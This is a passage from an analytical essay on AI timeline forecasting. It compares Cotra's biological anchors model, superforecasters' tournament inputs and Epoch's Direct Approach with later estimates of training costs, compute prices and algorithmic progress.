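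Hadshar agreed that the distribution was more subjective than the other inputs and affected the output more. She said the other inputs might make very little difference on Kokotajlo's view of the requirements, but that they move the median by about 40 years for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution. People with no view yet on the requirements, including Hadshar, could learn little from the comparison about when to expect TAI.

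Another commenter thought that the tournament's numbers would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's date, because they include so little growth in spending, and the same rough arithmetic supports this. With Cotra's 2020 values for everything else, and the short-horizon path's rate and limit for algorithms, a median of 2030 corresponds to a requirement of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. The superforecasters' inputs would reach that in about 2035. If Kokotajlo used Cotra's 2022 price of computation instead, the implied requirement is about ten times higher, and the superforecasters' inputs would reach it in about 2042. A delay of five to twelve years is significant for someone who expects TAI in 2030, though it is much shorter than 40 years.

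Slower growth in affordable computation also makes the date depend more on whether TAI needs 10²⁹ or 10³¹ FLOP. On Cotra's inputs, affordable computation grows by an order of magnitude about every four years until spending nears its ceiling. On the superforecasters' medians, this takes nine years. In the table of paths, moving from the short to the medium horizon therefore delays TAI by seven years on Cotra's inputs and by 23 on the superforecasters'.

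This helps to reconcile Kokotajlo's view with Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which plays down the choice of anchor. It argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon path (a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days) would barely change the model's estimates. That seems right on Cotra's inputs, since this path alone gives a date of about 2045, not far from the model's median. But removing anchors from both ends does not test Kokotajlo's proposal, which was to move the whole distribution towards lower requirements.

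The date of 2090 also combines Cotra's requirements with the superforecasters' spending forecasts without allowing for the effect that accepting her requirements would have on those forecasts. The commenter who expected a delay to Kokotajlo's date added that forecasters who shared his view of the requirements would probably also predict higher spending. The same applies, less strongly, to Cotra's distribution. A superforecaster who came to believe that a company could build TAI with an affordable training run would have a reason to expect companies to pay for it. The 2090 date is therefore probably later than the one the superforecasters would have given if Cotra had persuaded them about the requirements.

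### The same forecasts in another model

Hadshar and FRI also put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023. It resembles Cotra's model but estimates the training requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a network's performance improves as its training computation grows. FRI changed the inputs for current spending on the largest training run, the yearly growth in spending and the rate of algorithmic progress. By default, Epoch assumes spending grows by 34% to 91% a year, whereas the superforecasters' answers imply 6% to 11%.

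| Output | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The model's results vary slightly between runs, so these figures are averages of five runs. Epoch presented its defaults as extrapolations of past trends, and its staff did not offer 2036 as their considered forecast.

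The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by 29 years here, even though FRI kept Epoch's assumptions about hardware prices. The growth of spending was again the largest cause, followed closely by algorithmic progress, partly because Epoch's default rate of algorithmic progress was much faster than Cotra's. At Epoch's rate, the required computation halves every six to 17 months. The superforecasters' rate was faster than Cotra's but slower than Epoch's.

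With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a median 25 years earlier than Cotra's model does. Some of the gap comes from Epoch's more recent hardware data and other differences between the models, so it does not measure the effect of the requirements alone. But the 2090 date depends on using Cotra's model, and the same forecasts are compatible with a much earlier date.

### What the superforecasters themselves expected

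The superforecasters did not forecast any of these dates themselves. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% for TAI by 2070, and the Direct Approach model gives 53%. When FRI asked 78 superforecasters directly for that probability, their median answer was 3.75%.

The question came from a survey that FRI ran between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament had closed. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion between participants. Some respondents may have answered after the release of ChatGPT. To check whether the gap arose because different people had answered the survey and the tournament questions, FRI reran Cotra's model using only forecasts from superforecasters who had done both. The result for 2070 was still 35%.

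Part of the gap comes from the survey's demanding definition of TAI, a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave a higher probability, 13%, to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. Someone could expect such systems and still doubt that the economy would grow that fast, perhaps because of regulation or slow adoption.

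The rest probably comes from disagreement with the model itself. Hadshar and FRI judged from the tournament discussions that the forecasters were unlikely to accept its assumptions. Some teams recorded doubts that more computation and better versions of existing algorithms would be enough for AGI, and one recorded the view that current research was a dead end. In Cotra's model, that view would mean a much larger weight on "no path" than her 10%. If nothing else changed, the weight would have to be about 65% to lower the output for 2070 from 35% to 13%, and about 90% to lower it to 3.75%.

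The survey answers are also only a rough guide to the superforecasters' beliefs. Superforecasters gave a 3% probability that world GDP would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year up to 2100, which is lower than their 3.75% for the same event by 2070. The period to 2100 includes the period to 2070, so at least some respondents must have contradicted themselves. The experts' answers were further apart, at 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. The wording of the questions also mattered. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072.

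During the tournament, FRI had asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Around 30 superforecasters answered, giving median probabilities of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Cotra's model with their inputs gives 3%, 20% and 60%. The superforecasters' direct forecasts were therefore close to the model's result for 2050 and higher for 2100. They were much more sceptical about explosive economic growth than about whether AI would eventually become generally intelligent.

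## 2023 to 2026: Hadshar's verdict and the record since

In 2023, Hadshar published her view of the inputs. She expected Cotra to be closer to the truth on chip prices and spending, and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. She weighed the arguments each side had given and did no independent research. She had worked with FRI since November 2022, which she named as a possible source of bias.

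### Hadshar's best guesses

Hadshar based her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate that the best-value graphics processor offered 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Epoch had also found that leading processors improved by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and she extended that trend to get 5.97 × 10¹⁸. Her figure is higher than both Cotra's 2022 estimate and the superforecasters' median, but much closer to Cotra's.

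She chose a price halving time of 2.6 years, the superforecasters' most aggressive figure and close to Cotra's 2.5. She had no view on whether optical computing or other new technologies would arrive. She gave the superforecasters' median little weight because their near-term prices already looked wrong, although a wrong starting price is weak evidence of a wrong rate of decline. The Epoch trend she had just used implies a halving time of three years, which is closer to Cotra's figure than to the superforecasters' 4.1.

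Hadshar's main evidence on spending was Epoch's estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million, which already exceeded the superforecasters' median for 2024. Cotra's record was harder to judge, since she had predicted a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and GPT-3 cost only $4.6 million. Hadshar thought GPT-3 and GPT-4 could both fit Cotra's predictions if unreleased models were larger than released ones by as much as Cotra had guessed. For GPT-3, that implies an unreleased run of $9 million to $37 million, which is consistent with the predicted $20 million. The argument is weaker for GPT-4, which was itself unreleased in 2022, because it requires a second secret run several times larger.

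Hadshar estimated that the largest training run by 2025 would cost $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main forecast of $1 billion and her conservative one of $300 million. She also lengthened the doubling time of spending from 2.5 years to three. She considered Cotra's assumption of a clear incentive to build a transformative model an upper bound, as well as the comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She argued that governments might never take part, and that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated.

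Hadshar sided with the superforecasters on algorithms, though she thought it a stretch to extend forecasts about ImageNet to 2100. Kokotajlo had pointed her to a 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months, rather than every 13 to 16 months. Kokotajlo also argued that gains on existing benchmarks leave out entirely new abilities. Hadshar guessed that this mattered less than Cotra's opposite point that narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress. Still, she shortened Cotra's halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years, a range that includes the superforecasters' 1.6 years.

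With these inputs, the spreadsheet gives a probability of about 53% by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's. The largest training run in 2025 can use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as with Cotra's 2020 inputs. Slower growth in spending reduces the difference to about fivefold by 2050.

Hadshar declined to adopt 53% as her own forecast. She had not formed a view on the training requirements, and she distrusted models whose results depend so heavily on their assumptions. She would have changed her mind if the model had made TAI this century look almost impossible, or TAI soon look very likely, but she learned little from a middling result.

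### The dispute over the spending forecasts

In a comment on Hadshar's verdict, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "honestly baffled" by the superforecasters' spending figures. He took the most aggressive column to be the view of the most extreme forecaster, who would then expect a $70 million run in 2025 and a $140 million run in 2032. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. On Kokotajlo's reading, even the most extreme superforecaster expected a single run in 2032 to cost only about a quarter as much as the computing OpenAI had received before it built GPT-3.

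He corrected himself after Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out the mistake. The $140 million came from the fitted doubling time. The superforecasters' actual 95th percentile figure for 2030 was $250 million, and their median was $100 million. Kokotajlo still thought both numbers were too low.

Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, since they dated from the summer of 2022. That was before ChatGPT came out, before Microsoft made its much larger investment in OpenAI, and before the public knew much about GPT-4. Kokotajlo agreed about the timing but replied that Microsoft's 2019 investment and the success of GPT-3 were already public.

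The investment is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a company divides its computing among many runs and products. GPT-4, at $50 million, would have used only a tenth of Microsoft's $500 million. Costs after 2022 are much stronger evidence for his conclusion.

### The inputs against later measurements

The table compares the forecasts with estimates from 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 row, each side's figure is its 2025 figure plus one year of growth at that side's own rate.

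| Input | Cotra | Superforecaster median | Hadshar | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run by early 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $650 million | about $400 million |
| Costliest training run by mid-2026 | $1.3 billion | $38 million | $820 million | about $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ (in 2020); 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
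| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 3 years | about 9 months |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 2.3 years | 7 to 8 months |

The $400 million is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and probably trained mostly in 2024. It is 11 times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, nearly six times their 95th percentile for that date, and above their 95th percentile for 2030. Cotra's $1 billion was 2.5 times too high, and her conservative forecast of $300 million came closest. Hadshar correctly predicted that both sides would be wrong and the superforecasters much more so.

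The record for the most expensive run cannot fall, so the figure for the end of 2025 is at least $400 million. The estimate for mid-2026 comes from multiplying the $50 million estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because Poleg found that costs rose about tenfold after GPT-4. It would be higher if GPT-4 cost more.

According to Epoch's figures from early 2025, spending on the largest runs was growing 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 fits that pace. If that growth had continued, the largest run would have cost about $1.5 billion by July 2026, three times the figure derived from Poleg. Growth in spending on single runs may therefore have slowed, but two estimates from different sources are not enough to establish a new growth rate.

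Companies could have afforded larger training runs. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on all computing in 2024, roughly 17 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, whereas Cotra had assumed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run. Epoch AI (2026) reports that by January 2026 companies were building individual data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, comparable to AI companies' annual revenues. Some superforecasters had doubted that the largest single experiment would remain a useful measure of spending, and that doubt looks better founded than their numerical forecasts.

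FLOP per dollar is harder to score. Hadshar's 6 × 10¹⁸ extends a trend in how much performance the best processor offers for its price, but processors are only part of the cost of a training run. GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which at $50 million is 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If that figure then improved by 35% to 60% a year, the range that fits Epoch's hardware data, it would have reached 1.2 to 1.9 × 10¹⁸ by the start of 2025. That is roughly midway between the superforecasters' median and Cotra's 2022 estimate, so Hadshar's verdict in favor of Cotra on this input depends on the choice of measure.

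Comparing the total computation in the largest run avoids this problem. For 2025, the superforecasters' medians imply a largest run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what GPT-4 had used three years earlier, while Cotra's 2020 inputs imply 4 × 10²⁶. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The superforecasters, Cotra and Hadshar all underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Epoch estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year, halving every seven or eight months. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer to this rate than Cotra's range, as Hadshar expected. However, Epoch's estimate covers AI models in general, so it cannot settle Question 48, which asked only about ImageNet. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports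 that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But that price also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it does not measure training efficiency.

None of this settles the three long-run rates. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time for spending starts only in 2025, so fast growth before then does not refute it. The recent pace also cannot last, because if the cost of the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year from $400 million, it would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP in about 2032. Her case for falling chip prices relies heavily on technologies that may arrive decades from now, and nobody can yet tell whether algorithms will keep improving at close to their current speed.

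### How the forecasters did on other questions about AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a study of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers by the middle of that year. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes.

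| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

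FRI's summary of the study does not give results for spending, chip prices or ImageNet. It mentions "other AI progress indicators" among the resolved questions. These could include Questions 46 to 48, which all covered forecasts for the end of 2024.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the whole set of questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. The median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, but they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is relevant to the spending question, where many superforecasters had reasons to expect an earlier trend to flatten. However, some of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules.

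FRI also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. A superforecaster's record on AI benchmarks, good or bad, is therefore limited evidence about that person's judgement of long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including the second set of answers on spending, chip prices and ImageNet.

More recent forecasts have often erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had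 reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were often too low because he had assumed a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

This pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd had expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The survey's median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on the other tests.

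### Would faster algorithms have corrected Cotra's model?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that Cotra's model was mostly right but that one wrong number had thrown off its forecast. She and Tom Davidson, who published a related model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, mainly because algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the expected 30%. Alexander thought that correcting this number would have brought the forecast "very close".

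The figure of 3.6 is a poor summary of Cotra's inputs. They imply growth of about sevenfold a year up to 2025, while spending doubles every six months, and a little over twofold a year after that. Her forecast for the years Alexander examined was therefore closer to the outcome than his comparison suggests. The slowdown she expected after 2025 explains much of the gap between her dates and today's.

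Alexander took his numbers from a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, in which John Crox used Epoch's data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes Davidson's method as the same one used in biological anchors, but his model also lets AI speed up the research that improves AI. Davidson's model originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by around 2040, and Crox's update moved this to around 2030. Epoch's numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034, though Alexander attributes the change to around 2030 to them.

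The rest came from a lower training requirement. Crox estimated that late-2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to full automation would take about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from the 2024 systems, Crox therefore put the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶. Crox called this the more debatable of his two changes and admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. His result supports Kokotajlo's view that the requirement matters a great deal, as well as Alexander's view about algorithms.

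In Cotra's own spreadsheet, the limits on algorithmic savings would cancel most of Alexander's correction. The same rough arithmetic as before, with her 2020 prices and spending, gives these dates for when affordable computation reaches each path's median requirement:

| Path | Weight | Cotra's rates and limits | Threefold a year from 2025, with her limits | Threefold a year from 2025, no limits |
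|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2029 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2038 | 2035 | 2031 |
| Genome | 10% | 2045 | 2041 | 2035 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2045 | 2045 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2063 | 2063 | 2041 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2078 | 2078 | 2045 |

With the limits in place, the medium-horizon date does not move, and the model's median would hardly change. Without them, the medium-horizon date moves nine years earlier, to 2036, which is still later than the 2030 that Crox obtained from Davidson's model.

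The limits themselves now look doubtful. Threefold annual improvement since 2020 would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 700 in six years. That exceeds the hundredfold limit on the lifetime and short-horizon paths and approaches the thousandfold limit on the genome and medium-horizon paths. Cotra could reply that savings on today's models do not carry over fully to a transformative one, which was her reason for assuming a slower rate, but then the threefold rate would not belong in her model either.

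Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research, who objected that the model treats the rates for chip prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, when they are uncertain and may change over time. This makes the output too confident. A range of rates would have given more weight to early dates, although faster algorithms would have had little effect unless the limits were also given a range.

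Cotra has moved her own dates much further than any of these corrections to her algorithm rate would move them within the original limits. Her 2022 update put the median at 2040. She later told the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that her timelines were only slightly longer than his, which implied a 25% probability by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, roughly a fifth as much. She and Greenblatt were discussing a less demanding milestone than transformative AI, which makes the shift look larger than it was. But the 2020 figures were for an affordable training run, not a finished system, which makes it look smaller.
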